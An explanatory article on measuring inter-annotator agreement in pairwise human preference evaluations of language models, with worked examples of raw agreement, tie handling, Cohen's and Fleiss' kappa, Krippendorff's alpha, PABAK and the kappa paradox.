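# Inter-Annotator Agreement in Human Preference Evaluation of Language Models

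## Pairwise human judgements and why agreement is measured

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different people, working separately, give the same label to the same thing. In research on language models, the label is often a preference, where a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices to rank models and train new ones. For many requests, nobody can say whether a choice is right or wrong, so researchers check whether a second person makes the same choice.

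The people who do the judging are annotators. Some papers call them raters or labelers.

### One item, from prompt to label

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained a language model to follow instructions using only 1,000 hand-picked examples, then tested it. In one test prompt, a parent asked how to help a very bright six-year-old daughter make friends when she found the other children at school boring. The model, also called LIMA, offered some reassurance and then suggested talking with the girl about friendship, encouraging her interests, arranging play dates, teaching her social skills and giving her chances to practise.

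Suppose another model gave a much shorter response that suggested one after-school club and asked what the girl likes doing. The prompt and the two responses make one item.

Annotators in the LIMA study saw a question and two responses, labelled Answer A and Answer B. They were instructed to imagine that they had a super-intelligent AI assistant and needed help with the question themselves, so for a question about parenting, an annotator without children had to judge as a parent would. They had three options: A is significantly better, B is significantly better, or neither is.

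Responses should be assigned to the labels A and B at random. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) hid the models' names, randomised A and B separately for every item, and warned annotators in its guidelines not to assume that a letter always stood for the same model. Some people favour whichever response they read first, which would give one model extra votes if its response always came first. With a random order, this habit only adds noise.

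Our imagined annotator picks B. The researchers look up which model wrote B, then record the item number, the annotator number and the winning model. The record includes the annotator's reasons only if the researchers asked for them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to justify each choice in a sentence or two for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a large public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA.

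The options given to annotators vary between studies. Wang and colleagues used a six-point scale, running from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction. It had no tie, but annotators could reject both responses as invalid. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave four choices: A, B, tie, and "both bad / cannot judge".

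Even a tie means different things in different studies. An annotator who slightly prefers the short reply to the parent should answer "neither" in the LIMA study, because the difference is not significant, but "slightly better" on the five-point scale. Agreement figures from studies with different answer options are therefore hard to compare directly. Ties are common enough for this to matter. They made up 148 of the 821 judgements that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept.

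### What the labels are for

The simplest use of pairwise judgements is to calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's response to another's. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) formalises this as *p*, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers model B to model A, excluding ties. If *p* is one half, people have no overall preference. The experiment tests whether *p* differs from one half and in which direction.

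In the LIMA study, across 300 prompts, annotators preferred the response from Google's Bard 42% of the time and judged LIMA's equal or better 58% of the time. That gap is sizeable, though the 58% includes ties. Other gaps are much smaller. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared responses written with and without access to the user's stored personal information. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the responses written with access in 38.7% of comparisons and those written without it in 41.9%. With a gap of three points, it matters a good deal whether the same people would give the same answers again.

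Labels also train reward models. A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to stand for the response's quality. The usual formula turns the scores of two responses, *a* and *b*, into a predicted preference:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(R(*a*) − R(*b*))

Here R is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. When two responses have equal scores, the predicted split is even. When *a* leads by one point, people are predicted to choose it about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Training adjusts R until the preferred responses in the collected labels tend to score higher. Developers then adjust the language model itself towards responses with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A bias that many annotators share, such as favouring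 long lists, can pass through both steps into the finished model.

The third use is to test model judges, which are language models that compare or score responses in place of people, usually because they are faster and cheaper. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat their whole comparison using the human annotators' instructions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a model judge with access to the user's stored information picked the user's preferred response only 59.6% of the time.

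A model's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 people assess 900 assistant responses, one at a time rather than in pairs, with about five assessments of each. It measured agreement with alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.583 against the average human score, while individual people reached only 0.320 against the average of the others.

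### Judging without an answer key

A computer can check a sum or run a piece of code. Wang and colleagues argue that human feedback matters most where no such check exists, such as in a request for an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all count. The parent's question is similar, because two parents could prefer different replies without either being mistaken. One who wants a plan may prefer the list of ideas, and one who wants to talk the problem through may prefer the short reply that ends with a question.

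Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale. Tasks such as counting how often a name occurs in a document are at one end, where any disagreement means somebody miscounted. Image classification is in the middle, since good guidelines settle most cases but some pictures are ambiguous. Tasks at the far end, such as identifying sexist language, require annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and Kraus and Kroll hold that these tasks have no single correct label. A choice between two pieces of parenting advice belongs near that end.

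Some pairwise comparisons include a reference answer. *Learning When to Trust* showed its annotators one beside the two responses and made correctness the main consideration. A researcher who has a reference answer can grade the annotators against it, but otherwise can only check whether the same process would produce the same labels again.

The argument for accepting this substitute is old in computational linguistics. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, Artstein and Poesio reason that people who consistently produce similar labels have probably understood the instructions in a similar way and will continue to apply them that way. Such consistency does not prove that the labels are correct, but they treat it as a necessary condition for showing that they are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses agreement to compare groups of annotators without defining a correct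 answer. Across 14 papers, agreement with human coders averaged an alpha of 0.329 for language models and 0.199 for crowdworkers.

The substitute works less well for preferences than for counting. If Kraus and Kroll are right about subjective tasks, two careful people can disagree, so low agreement alone does not show that anyone did bad work.

Measuring agreement requires at least two people to judge the same item. Items judged by more than one annotator are called the overlap. Judging an item again uses money that could have paid for judging a new one, and studies differ widely in how much overlap they include. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on 50 items, while Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge every item in a dataset of more than 40,000. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had no overlap because its participants judged responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and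 a stranger could not judge which response suited the participant.

### Who the annotators are

Zhou and colleagues used crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit through an online platform and usually pay by the task. *HumanAgencyBench* used one such platform, Prolific. Researchers can hire crowdworkers quickly and typically never meet them.

Wang and colleagues used two contractors instead, Scale AI and Translated, which supplied more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Contractors can train people before the work starts. For an earlier dataset in the same series, candidates had to take a course and pass trial assignments before they could join. The two contractors' annotators also needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics responses, and experience as software engineers to judge code.

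Researchers sometimes run an author check, in which they judge a sample of items themselves and compare their answers with the collected labels. They know better than anyone what the instructions were supposed to mean, but they may also be hoping for a particular result.

Using expert annotators does not guarantee quality. In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, James (2026) notes that specialists apply technical concepts more consistently, but that a group of similar experts may agree because they share the same biases. Crowdsourced judgements are noisier, but James considers them valuable where opinion is really divided.

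Many studies of crowdwork concern one platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. It opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up, according to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). Kauffman, who relied on it for a full-time income, describes the work as typically underpaid. The platform shut permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), but papers from the past two decades use its vocabulary.

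The person or company that posted work was called a requester. The unit of work was a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, and each worker who accepted one received an assignment. If five people judged the parent's item, that was one HIT with five assignments. Amazon recommended using several workers per HIT to check quality or to find biases in subjective questions. A worker received the reward when the requester approved the assignment, or when the system approved it automatically after a deadline.

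Requesters could restrict a HIT to workers with certain qualifications, which were attributes of a worker's account. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists the common ones: location, number of HITs approved, approval rate, and a "Masters" status that Amazon gave to workers with a long record of superior performance. The approval rate was the percentage of a worker's past assignments that requesters had approved. But the system set it at 100% until a worker had submitted 100 assignments, so a newcomer passed any filter based on the rate alone.

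Requesters therefore often added a minimum number of approved HITs. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that papers rarely report this threshold. Three that did used 1,000, while advice outside computer science was to use 100. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023), which asked workers whether a picture matched a text, required an approval rate above 98%, more than 5,000 approved HITs, a location in one of four English-speaking countries, and a qualification test of five examples.

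These filters are a weaker check on preference work than they appear. An approval rate measures how rarely requesters rejected a worker's submissions, and a requester has little ground for rejecting an answer of "B is better" when the worker was comparing two pieces of parenting advice.

### Reliability and validity

Two annotators who both choose the short reply to the parent agree with each other. One annotator who chooses it on Monday and again on Thursday shows within-annotator consistency. Both are forms of reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent judgements give the same result. According to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), the social scientist Klaus Krippendorff calls consistency over time stability and consistency between people reproducibility. He distinguishes both from accuracy, which requires a known standard.

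To measure the stability of judgements, researchers show people the same items again after a delay. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with ten participants after three days and hid their earlier choices. The participants preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% when their first answer had been "much better" and 59% when it had been "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible, and it led the researchers to test their reward model only on the strong preferences.

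When people are inconsistent in their own judgements, this also limits how often they agree with each other. If each person chooses a given response with a fixed probability and answers independently each time, different people cannot, on average, agree with each other more often than they repeat their own choices.

Annotators who are individually consistent can still disagree with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were, then later showed them some of the pairs again in reversed order. Individuals' ratings were highly consistent. Between individuals, alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning, which suggests that each annotator had a settled idea of "similar in meaning" but that these ideas differed.

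A judgement is valid to the degree that it measures what it is meant to measure, and high reliability does not guarantee validity. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA research team that sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting its coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action series about a Texas Ranger, which few viewers would accept.

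*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in preference labels. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. An annotator who always reads it as "actionable" will choose the list of play dates and clubs today and again next month, and will pass every consistency test. But if the researchers wanted to know which reply would comfort a worried parent, that annotator is reliably measuring something else. A second annotator with the same reading would raise the agreement figure without fixing this.

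James recommends that researchers publish evidence of validity alongside their agreement scores, such as examples of ambiguous cases or comparisons with an external reference. For the parent's question, that reference might be whether the girl made any friends, and a preference label contains no information about that.

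## Formulas for agreement between annotators

Suppose two annotators, Priya and Tom, separately judge the same 100 comparisons. For each one, they can answer "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". The invented counts below show how many comparisons received each pair of answers.

| | Tom: A | Tom: B | Tom: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya: A | 34 | 9 | 5 | 48 |
| Priya: B | 8 | 30 | 4 | 42 |
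| Priya: tie | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 46 | 42 | 12 | 100 |

Both annotators chose A on 34 items, B on 30, and a tie on 3. They picked opposite winners on 17 items. On the remaining 16, one picked a winner and the other called a tie.

### Three ways to count a tie

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer:

raw agreement = (34 + 30 + 3) / 100 = 67%

This formula treats "tie" as a third answer, so if Priya picks A, it counts the same amount of disagreement whether Tom picks B or calls a tie. That seems harsh, since a tie is closer to her choice than B is.

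Tie-discounted accuracy softens this. Zhou and colleagues used it to check the annotations in the LIMA study. It gives one point for the same answer, half a point when exactly one annotator chose a tie, and nothing for opposite winners:

tie-discounted accuracy = (67 + ½ × 16) / 100 = 75%

Researchers can also drop every item that either annotator marked as a tie. Priya and Tom agree on 64 of the remaining 81 items, or 79%.

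The same 100 pairs of answers therefore give 67%, 75% or 79% agreement, depending on the formula. The gap can be wider in real data. In *ReFigBench* (2026), AI systems rebuilt scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, and people compared the results. People preferred one side in 2,990 of 4,270 judgements, and an automated judge chose the same side in 72.4% of those 2,990. The judge rarely gives two results equal scores, so under raw agreement nearly every human tie would count as a disagreement. If the judge never tied, its raw agreement over all 4,270 judgements would be about 51%, and its tie-discounted accuracy about 66%.

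*ReFigBench* also compared the judge's 72.4% with agreement between people, which was 59.1% on 154 pairs that more than one person had judged. That is 91 out of 154, which suggests that the human figure includes ties while the judge's figure leaves them out. Some of the judge's apparent advantage may come from that difference. Readers cannot compare two published percentages until they know how each study treated ties.

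All three formulas compare two annotators at a time. With a larger group, researchers can average the result over every pair. Some instead report the share of items on which everybody agrees, which is how *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines raw agreement. The two methods can give very different results. If three annotators chose by tossing coins, any two would agree on about half the items, but all three would agree on only about a quarter.

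### What guessing would score

Priya and Tom would sometimes agree even if they never read the responses. If each tossed a coin to choose between A and B, both would pick A a quarter of the time and both would pick B another quarter, so their raw agreement would average 50%.

A tie option changes this baseline. Suppose each guesser answers "tie" with probability *t* and otherwise tosses a coin, so that A and B each have probability (1 − *t*)/2. There are three ways to earn points on tie-discounted accuracy:

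- Both answer "tie", with probability *t*², for one point.
- Both pick the same winner, with probability (1 − *t*)²/2, for one point.
- Exactly one answers "tie", with probability 2*t*(1 − *t*), for half a point.

The expected score is therefore

*t*² + (1 − *t*)²/2 + *t*(1 − *t*) = (1 + *t*²)/2

This is never below one half. A lazier strategy does better still. Someone who always answers "tie" earns a full point whenever the other annotator also chose a tie, and half a point the rest of the time. Against a careful annotator who chooses ties at rate *t*, that comes to

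*t* + (1 − *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*)/2

| Tie rate *t* | Two guessers: raw agreement | Two guessers: tie-discounted accuracy | Always "tie" against a careful annotator: tie-discounted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 41.5% | 50.5% | 55% |
| 25% | 34.4% | 53.1% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 75% |

In the last row, a person who reads nothing reaches the same 75% that Priya and Tom achieved by working.

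Annotators differ widely in how often they choose ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts compared works for aesthetic quality, one annotator never used the tie option and another used it in 25.7% of comparisons. Someone who always answered "tie" would score about 63% against the second annotator. Annotators who chose more ties tended to agree less with the group's consensus.

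### Cohen's kappa

A chance-corrected measure subtracts what guessing would produce. The most common one is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the gain over chance, and the bottom is the largest gain possible. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

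To find *p*ₑ, Cohen's formula imagines that both annotators keep their own totals but scatter their answers over the items at random. Priya picked A on 48% of items and Tom on 46%, so both would pick A on 0.48 × 0.46 of them. Adding the same product for B and for ties gives

*p*ₑ = (0.48 × 0.46) + (0.42 × 0.42) + (0.10 × 0.12) = 0.409

κ = (0.67 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.409) = 0.44

Priya and Tom therefore achieved 44% of the agreement that was available beyond chance.

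When there are two options and each annotator chooses each one half the time, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to κ = 2*p*ₒ − 1. Raw agreement of 75% becomes a kappa of 0.5, 80% becomes 0.6 and 90% becomes 0.8. This conversion helps when comparing papers, because a kappa of 0.6 can look worse than another study's 80% agreement even when the two results are equivalent. With ties removed, Priya and Tom agree on 79% of the remaining 81 items. The conversion gives a kappa of 0.58, as does the full calculation.

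Cohen's kappa measures agreement between exactly two annotators, using only the items that both labelled. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had physicians mark answers as correct or incorrect, let them abstain, and calculated kappa only from pairs of ratings in which neither physician had abstained. This is reasonable, but people probably abstain more on hard cases, and removing hard cases tends to raise agreement, so the abstention rate should be reported with the kappa.

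Ordinary kappa treats a tie as a separate answer, just as raw agreement does. Weighted kappa allows partial disagreements. The researcher gives each kind of disagreement a size, then calculates

κ_w = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement observed and *D*ₑ is the average expected by chance. Suppose a tie sits midway between A and B, so that "A against tie" has size ½ and "A against B" has size 1. For Priya and Tom, *D*ₒ is (16 × ½ + 17)/100 = 0.25, *D*ₑ is 0.493, and weighted kappa is 0.49. The 0.25 is exactly what their tie-discounted accuracy of 75% falls short of 100%. Weighted kappa with these sizes is simply tie-discounted accuracy with chance removed.

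Many researchers use quadratic weights, which square the distances, so "A against tie" counts a quarter as much as "A against B". With these weights, Priya and Tom score 0.53. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) used quadratic weights when people chose which of two images better matched a description or called it a tie. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.405 to 0.874 and averaged 0.681. An unweighted kappa on the same answers could be noticeably lower.

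Weighted kappa can also account for strength of preference, but it can penalise two annotators who agree on the winner more than two who pick opposite winners. On the six-point scale of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has no tie, "A is slightly better" is one step from "B is slightly better" but two steps from "A is much better". Quadratic weights therefore penalise the second difference four times as much as the first, even though both annotators prefer A. The winner usually matters most for training a reward model, so it makes sense to report agreement on the winner separately.

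### More than two annotators

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Each item must have the same number of labels, *n*, but different people can supply them, which suits crowdwork. If *n*_c annotators chose answer *c* on an item, the agreement on that item is

*P* = Σ *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

For each item, *P* is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer. When five people split 3–2, *P* is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.4. The researcher averages *P* over all items to get the observed agreement. To get the chance agreement, the researcher pools all the labels, finds the overall share of each answer, and adds up the squares of these shares. The observed and chance agreement are then combined as in Cohen's kappa.

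Pooling makes no visible difference for Priya and Tom, whose kappa is 0.44 under both formulas. It matters when annotators choose A at different rates. Suppose Priya chooses A on 70 of 100 items and Tom on 30, with no ties, and they agree on 60. Cohen's formula keeps their totals separate, which gives a chance agreement of 42% and a kappa of 0.31. Fleiss' formula pools the totals into an even split, which gives a chance agreement of 50% and a kappa of 0.20. Cohen's kappa is higher because the two annotators lean in opposite directions. When researchers have randomised which response is A, leaning towards either letter is a fault, and it would be odd to give credit for it.

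Krippendorff's alpha removes the requirement for equal numbers of labels:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Any number of annotators can take part. If two of five annotators skip an item, the other three labels still count. Only items with a single label drop out, because they contain no pair to compare. The researcher also chooses how to measure disagreement, including whether a tie is a separate answer or a midpoint, and whether to keep the grades of a graded scale or collapse them.

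With ties as a separate answer, *D*ₒ for Priya and Tom is 0.33. Their pooled labels are 94 As, 84 Bs and 22 ties, and two drawn without replacement differ with probability 0.594. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.33/0.594 = 0.444, and Cohen's kappa is 0.441. The two measures are often close, but they can differ because alpha pools the labels, as Fleiss' kappa does. In the example where Priya and Tom lean in opposite directions, alpha is 0.20 and Cohen's kappa is 0.31. James, however, describes the two as mathematically equivalent for two annotators with no missing labels.

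Leave-one-out agreement works differently. It compares each annotator with the most common answer among the others:

leave-one-out agreement = the average, over all items and annotators, of (1 if the annotator's answer matches the most common answer among the others, 0 if not)

*HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, collected four human judgements per item and compared each one with the most common answer among the other three. A model judge can be scored against the same groups of three, which puts people and models on one scale. The calculation works with missing labels, although a smaller group gives a less stable reference. It also needs a rule for cases where the others have no most common answer, such as one vote each for A, B and tie. The calculation doesn't account for strength of preference unless researchers treat each grade as a separate answer.

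Leave-one-out agreement is usually higher than agreement between pairs. Suppose each annotator independently has an 80% chance of choosing the better response on every item. Two annotators then agree 68% of the time, but one annotator agrees with the majority of three others 74% of the time, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than an individual.

Small changes in the calculation can inflate the result. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which designers compared AI-generated graphic designs, had five votes on each pair. It calculated leave-one-out agreement as the larger number of votes divided by five, and reported an average of 0.741. This method counts each annotator's own vote in the majority it is compared with, so a 3–2 split scores 0.6. The correct score is 0.3 if an even split counts as half a match, because holding out one of the three votes leaves the others split 2–2, and holding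 out one of the two leaves the others 3–1 against it. Five people tossing coins would average 0.69 by the method in *TASTE*, so 0.741 is only about 0.05 above chance. The other figures in *TASTE* imply that the correct calculation would give roughly 0.60.

| Measure | Annotators | Missing labels | Ties | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Uses items that both labelled | Separate answer, unless removed | Ignored, unless each grade is a separate answer |
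| Tie-discounted accuracy | Two, or an average over pairs | Uses items that both labelled | Half a point when exactly one chose a tie | Ignored |
| Cohen's kappa | Exactly two | Uses items that both labelled | Separate answer, or a midpoint if weighted | Only if weighted |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, with equal numbers per item | Not allowed | Separate answer | Ignored, unless each grade is a separate answer |
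| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Uses every item with at least two labels | Separate answer or midpoint | Included if the researcher chooses a graded distance |
| Leave-one-out agreement | Usually three or more | Allowed, with a less stable reference | Separate answer, with a rule for split votes | Ignored, unless each grade is a separate answer |

### High agreement with a kappa of zero

In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether AI assistants can tell when to set aside something they remember about a user. They used pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford anything in one situation but has only enough credit for the self-serve urn in the other.

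Two annotators independently checked 200 of these pairs, after some of the situations had undergone revision. They answered several questions about each.

| Question | Judgements | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the preference apply in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
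| Is the pair a controlled comparison? | 200 | 99.5% | 0.000 |
| Is this candidate reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

The annotators agreed least often on the question about the candidate replies, yet that question has the second-highest kappa. They disagreed about whether a pair was properly controlled for only one of the 200 pairs, but kappa for that question is zero.

The arithmetic is short. One annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. If they had kept those totals and scattered their answers at random, they would both have accepted 1 × 0.995 of the pairs and both rejected 0 × 0.005 of them. Chance agreement is therefore 0.995, exactly the same as the observed agreement:

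κ = (0.995 − 0.995) / (1 − 0.995) = 0

One annotator judged the request unanswerable in 3 situations and the other did so in 6 different situations. Observed agreement was 97.75% and chance agreement was about 97.77%, so kappa was slightly negative. When both annotators said every preference was still valid, chance agreement was 100%, so kappa was zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It arises because, when almost every answer is "yes", two people can agree almost perfectly without showing that they can recognise a "no". Lu and colleagues write that agreement on the dominant category "does not establish agreement on the exceptions". A kappa of zero in this case means that the sample contains no evidence of shared skill at finding bad pairs, but it isn't evidence that the annotators were guessing.

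Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, used data from dogs to isolate how the balance of "yes" and "no" ratings affects kappa. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), 52 "yes" and one "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the agreed cases to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the seven disagreements, raw agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

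Pairwise preferences are partly protected from this problem, depending on how researchers record the answers. Suppose one model is much stronger than another, and two annotators each prefer its response on 90 of 100 items. They agree on 86. If researchers record the winning model's name, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.22. If they record the letters A and B, which they assigned at random for each item, both letters win about half the time. Chance agreement falls to about 50%, and kappa rises to about 0.72. Nobody's preference has changed. (Both annotators' answers must use the same lettering for each item, even if the two people saw the responses in different orders.)

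Kappa on the letters compares the annotators' agreement with that of people who know nothing about the models, while kappa on the model names measures whether the annotators agree about which items the weaker model did better on. A paper that reports one kappa for pairwise preferences should state which version it used, since the gap between the two versions can be larger than any real difference between two groups of annotators.

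### The prevalence-adjusted alternative

A common response to the paradox is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. Prevalence is how common each answer is, and bias here means that annotators use the answers at different rates. PABAK ignores both and assumes that chance spreads answers evenly over the available options. With *k* options, chance agreement is always 1/*k*:

PABAK = (*p*ₒ − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*) = (*k**p*ₒ − 1) / (*k* − 1)

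For two options, PABAK is 2*p*ₒ − 1, the shortcut that holds for kappa when answers are balanced. Priya and Tom had three options, so their PABAK is 0.51, and the two-option formula would wrongly give 0.34. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which used PABAK to compare a model judge with people on simulated legal exchanges, warns against assuming a chance level of one half when there are more than two categories.

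PABAK is a newer name for a formula that is algebraically the same as *S*, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published in 1954. James describes *S* as rarely used in research, but it appears in several papers from 2026 under the name PABAK.

On the question about controlled pairs in *PairPref*, kappa was zero, but PABAK would be 0.99. The two measures are nearly equal when answers are balanced. *AVCORP* (2026) had annotators choose between two traces labelled A and B, and a model judge matched the annotators' shared choice on 95 of 97 items. Kappa was 0.957 and PABAK was 0.959.

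PABAK depends only on the raw agreement and the number of options, so two people who approve everything without looking get a perfect 1. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give to different groups in India, reported PABAK without kappa because its validators had approved the great majority of translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Its reasoning about kappa is correct, but the high PABAK cannot show whether the validators would have agreed about which translations were bad.

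Chen, Faris and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, compared the diagnosis codes in 4,008 hospital records with a detailed review of the same patients' charts. Reviewers found obesity in 8.31% of the charts, but the codes recorded it in only 1.85%. PABAK was 0.86, because both sources agreed that most patients did not have the condition, while kappa was 0.28. The codes were a poor guide to obesity because coding rules barred staff from recording it in many cases.

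Chen and colleagues recommend reporting positive and negative agreement alongside kappa. If *a* is the number of items on which both said "yes", *d* the number on which both said "no", and *b* and *c* the two kinds of disagreement, then

positive agreement = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

negative agreement = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*)

For obesity, positive agreement was 0.30 and negative agreement was 0.96. For the dogs in the study by Kowalska and colleagues, the pattern was reversed, with 94% agreement on "yes" and 22% on "no". Separate figures for each answer show where agreement is low, which neither kappa nor PABAK can do. In the *PairPref* check of controlled pairs, agreement was almost perfect on acceptance and zero on rejection, but the rejection figure is based on a single rejected pair.

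Another alternative is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement from the actual shares of the answers, but its estimate stays low when one answer dominates. Kowalska and colleagues describe it as a robust alternative that avoids PABAK's assumption of an even split. AC1 is no better at revealing disagreement about rare cases, and it would also be above 0.99 on the controlled pairs.

### "Fair", "moderate" and "substantial"

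Papers often describe a kappa with a word, usually from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries, and other authors drew different ones. Priya and Tom's 0.44 is "moderate" on this scale and "fair to good" on one by Fleiss. By convention, social scientists often treat data with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.667 as too unreliable to use.

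*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* advises against such labels for three reasons. First, acceptable agreement depends on the purpose, so a level that is adequate for recreational runners measuring their heart rate may be too low in medicine. Second, Landis and Koch designed their scale for one particular kappa, but researchers apply it to other measures that give different values for the same data. Third, labels usually leave out the uncertainty in the estimate, which confidence intervals would show. *RupeeBias* has the second problem because it used the Landis and Koch scale to call its PABAK values "almost perfect".

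Even on a single measure, equally accurate annotators can receive different agreement labels. Suppose two annotators each find the correct answer 85% of the time, and their mistakes are random. With two equally common options, their expected kappa is 0.49, or "moderate". With ten, it is 0.69, or "substantial", because random mistakes coincide less often when there are more wrong answers to choose from.

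Fixed cut-offs can still be useful if researchers set them in advance for a definite purpose. *Reading Between The Lines* used a judge's scores as evidence for its main claims only where PABAK reached 0.70, or 0.60 with support from another chance-corrected measure. It reported the weaker results but did not rely on them. The rule is clear, but a PABAK of 0.70 corresponds to 85% raw agreement with two options and 80% with three.

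### Choosing a measure

James recommends choosing a measure by the type of label, the number of annotators and whether labels are missing. Cohen's kappa is the usual choice for two annotators who labelled everything. Fleiss' kappa suits larger groups when every item has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible measure and the natural choice for crowdwork in which different people judge different items. Weighted kappa or alpha can handle ordered answers. James notes that recent studies report AC1 beside kappa when one answer dominates.

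Raw agreement is still useful as a simple baseline. James recommends reporting it with a chance-corrected measure, a confidence interval and the distribution of votes on each item, but cites research finding that dataset papers often report kappa without considering imbalance in the answers, sample size or annotator expertise.

For pairwise preferences, that list should also include the treatment of ties and the choice between letters and model names. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the relative frequency in every cell of the table, which would settle most of these questions. For Priya and Tom, that means nine numbers, from which anyone can recalculate the raw agreement, the tie-discounted accuracy and each kappa.

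## What an agreement rate says about the labels

Priya and Tom, the two imagined annotators, agreed on 79% of the comparisons in which both picked a winner. To infer the quality of their labels from that figure, researchers have to assume something about why the two disagreed. The simplest assumption is that every disagreement comes from a mistake by one of them.

### When every item has a better response

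Suppose one response is truly better on every item, each annotator finds it with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. Ties are not allowed. Two annotators then agree when both are right, which has probability *p*², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². The agreement rate *a* is therefore

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

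With 82% agreement, 2*a* − 1 is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and *p* is 0.90. With 63% agreement, *p* is about 0.755. Priya and Tom's 79% agreement implies that each was right about 88% of the time. The labels are right more often than the annotators agree because a mistake by either person is enough to cause a disagreement.

The equation has a second solution, in which annotators are right only 24.5% of the time. They would also agree on 63% of items, because they would usually pick the same wrong response. This could happen if people had to judge medical answers they didn't understand and the worse answers sounded more confident. The agreement rate can't rule this out, so anyone using the formula has to assume that annotators do better than guessing.

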